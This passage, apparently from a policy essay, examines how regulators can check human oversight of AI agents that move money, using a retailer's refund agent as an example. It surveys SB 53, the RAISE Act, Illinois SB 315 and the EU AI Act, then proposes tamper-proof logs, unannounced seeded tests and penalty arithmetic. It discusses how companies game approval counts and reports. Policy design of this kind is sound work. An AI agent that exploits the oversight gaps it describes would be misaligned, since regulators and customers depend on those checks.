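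Their example is an aid organization in Asia, which they call TDO. Its head office in Britain introduced a count of "beneficiaries" to satisfy donors. The Asian office took the count seriously, so it dropped projects whose benefits were hard to count and repeated ones that raised the total. It built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director for Asia said the office saw this as a failure, even though it was a success story "in the books".

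Ramoglou and colleagues limit their claim to accounting and auditing practices that turn an organization's work into numbers, and exclude ethical commitments such as respect for people and the environment. An unspoken expectation is also difficult to prove, since a policymaker who had one would probably deny it. Their argument doesn't cover a limit on what an agent can pay. A demand for monthly statistics on human approvals is much closer to the practices they describe, and could lead the retailer to send reviewers thousands of trivial refunds just to raise the count.

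Outsiders can get some idea of what a regulator wants by looking at how it uses the evidence it receives. If the regulator collects 400 approval reports a year and has never asked a company about one, companies will reasonably conclude that filing reports is all it expects.

### What current laws let a regulator see

The newest US state laws on AI apply to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start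 of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

Edelman's argument applies to these laws too. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a risk becomes serious, and must then follow it. Vague thresholds make the framework easier to follow. An independent auditor can report whether the developer followed its framework, but this won't help much if the framework requires little.

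The EU AI Act is broader because it also covers organizations that use AI systems. For uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, developers must design systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

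The table compares what each law makes available to regulators without a lawsuit.

| Law | Documents | Records | Seeded tests | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Public audit summary | Not routinely | No provision | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Not routinely | No provision | Critical incidents only |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Not routinely | No provision | Critical incidents only |
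| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework | Through the auditor, from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Critical incidents only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Technical documentation | Logs, on request | Possible in some cases | Serious incidents |

The EU comes closest to allowing seeded tests. Its general product rules let authorities inspect without notice and obtain products under a cover identity. Under the AI Act, authorities can also arrange technical testing when the documents are not enough to show whether a high-risk system has violated people's fundamental rights. An authority could use such powers to send matched applications to a hiring agent and see whether a person reviews the rejections. The main duties don't apply yet, so it is unknown how often authorities will do this.

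Incident reports are weak outcome data for most agents because the reporting thresholds are high. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that issues refunds could lose money every day for years without coming close to either threshold.

A regulator could not learn from any of these laws whether the retailer's approval step works. The retailer doesn't develop frontier models, and refunds are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and accounting, still apply to the retailer, but they don't require it to show that a person reviewed the agent's payments. The state laws may make the underlying model safer, but the bulk-credit tool is the retailer's own mistake.

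### What a rule for companies that use agents could ask for

These studies suggest a different kind of rule for companies whose agents can move money or make important decisions about people, though nobody has tested all its parts together.

1. **A declaration from everyone.** Each company above a certain size states whether it uses such an agent, so that silence is a breach.
2. **Records from a separate system.** The company keeps a log that neither the agent nor its vendor can edit, and gives it to the regulator on request.
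3. **Unannounced tests.** The regulator, or an auditor it assigns, can place harmless violations in the workflow without telling the company when.
4. **Credit for reported failures.** A company pays less for a problem that it found, reported and fixed. A policy or certificate earns no discount.

The regulator also has to visit often enough for its fines to deter companies. Suppose the retailer saves $60,000 a year by not employing a refund reviewer, and a visit would always reveal this. If the regulator visits 5% of companies each year, the fine must exceed $1.2 million before ignoring the rule costs more, on average, than complying. If it visits half of them, a fine just above $120,000 is enough. Regulators with small budgets may prefer rare visits and large fines, but courts can be reluctant to impose a million-dollar fine for a missing reviewer, and companies may know this.

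Such a rule would be too expensive to impose on every small shop with a chatbot. A regulator could start with agents whose payments exceed a set total each year, and accept a hard limit in the payment software instead of human review. The retailer could then avoid most of the cost by blocking large refunds on every route and sending the few exceptions to a person. A regulator can test such a limit in an afternoon by trying to make payments that exceed it.

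Companies would also try to exploit the credit for reported failures, perhaps by reporting dozens of trivial ones. The regulator can check for this by comparing the reports with its own tests. If the retailer reports 30 late approvals in a year but no improper refunds, and the seeded tests show that its reviewers miss most improper refunds, the reports shouldn't earn it a discount.
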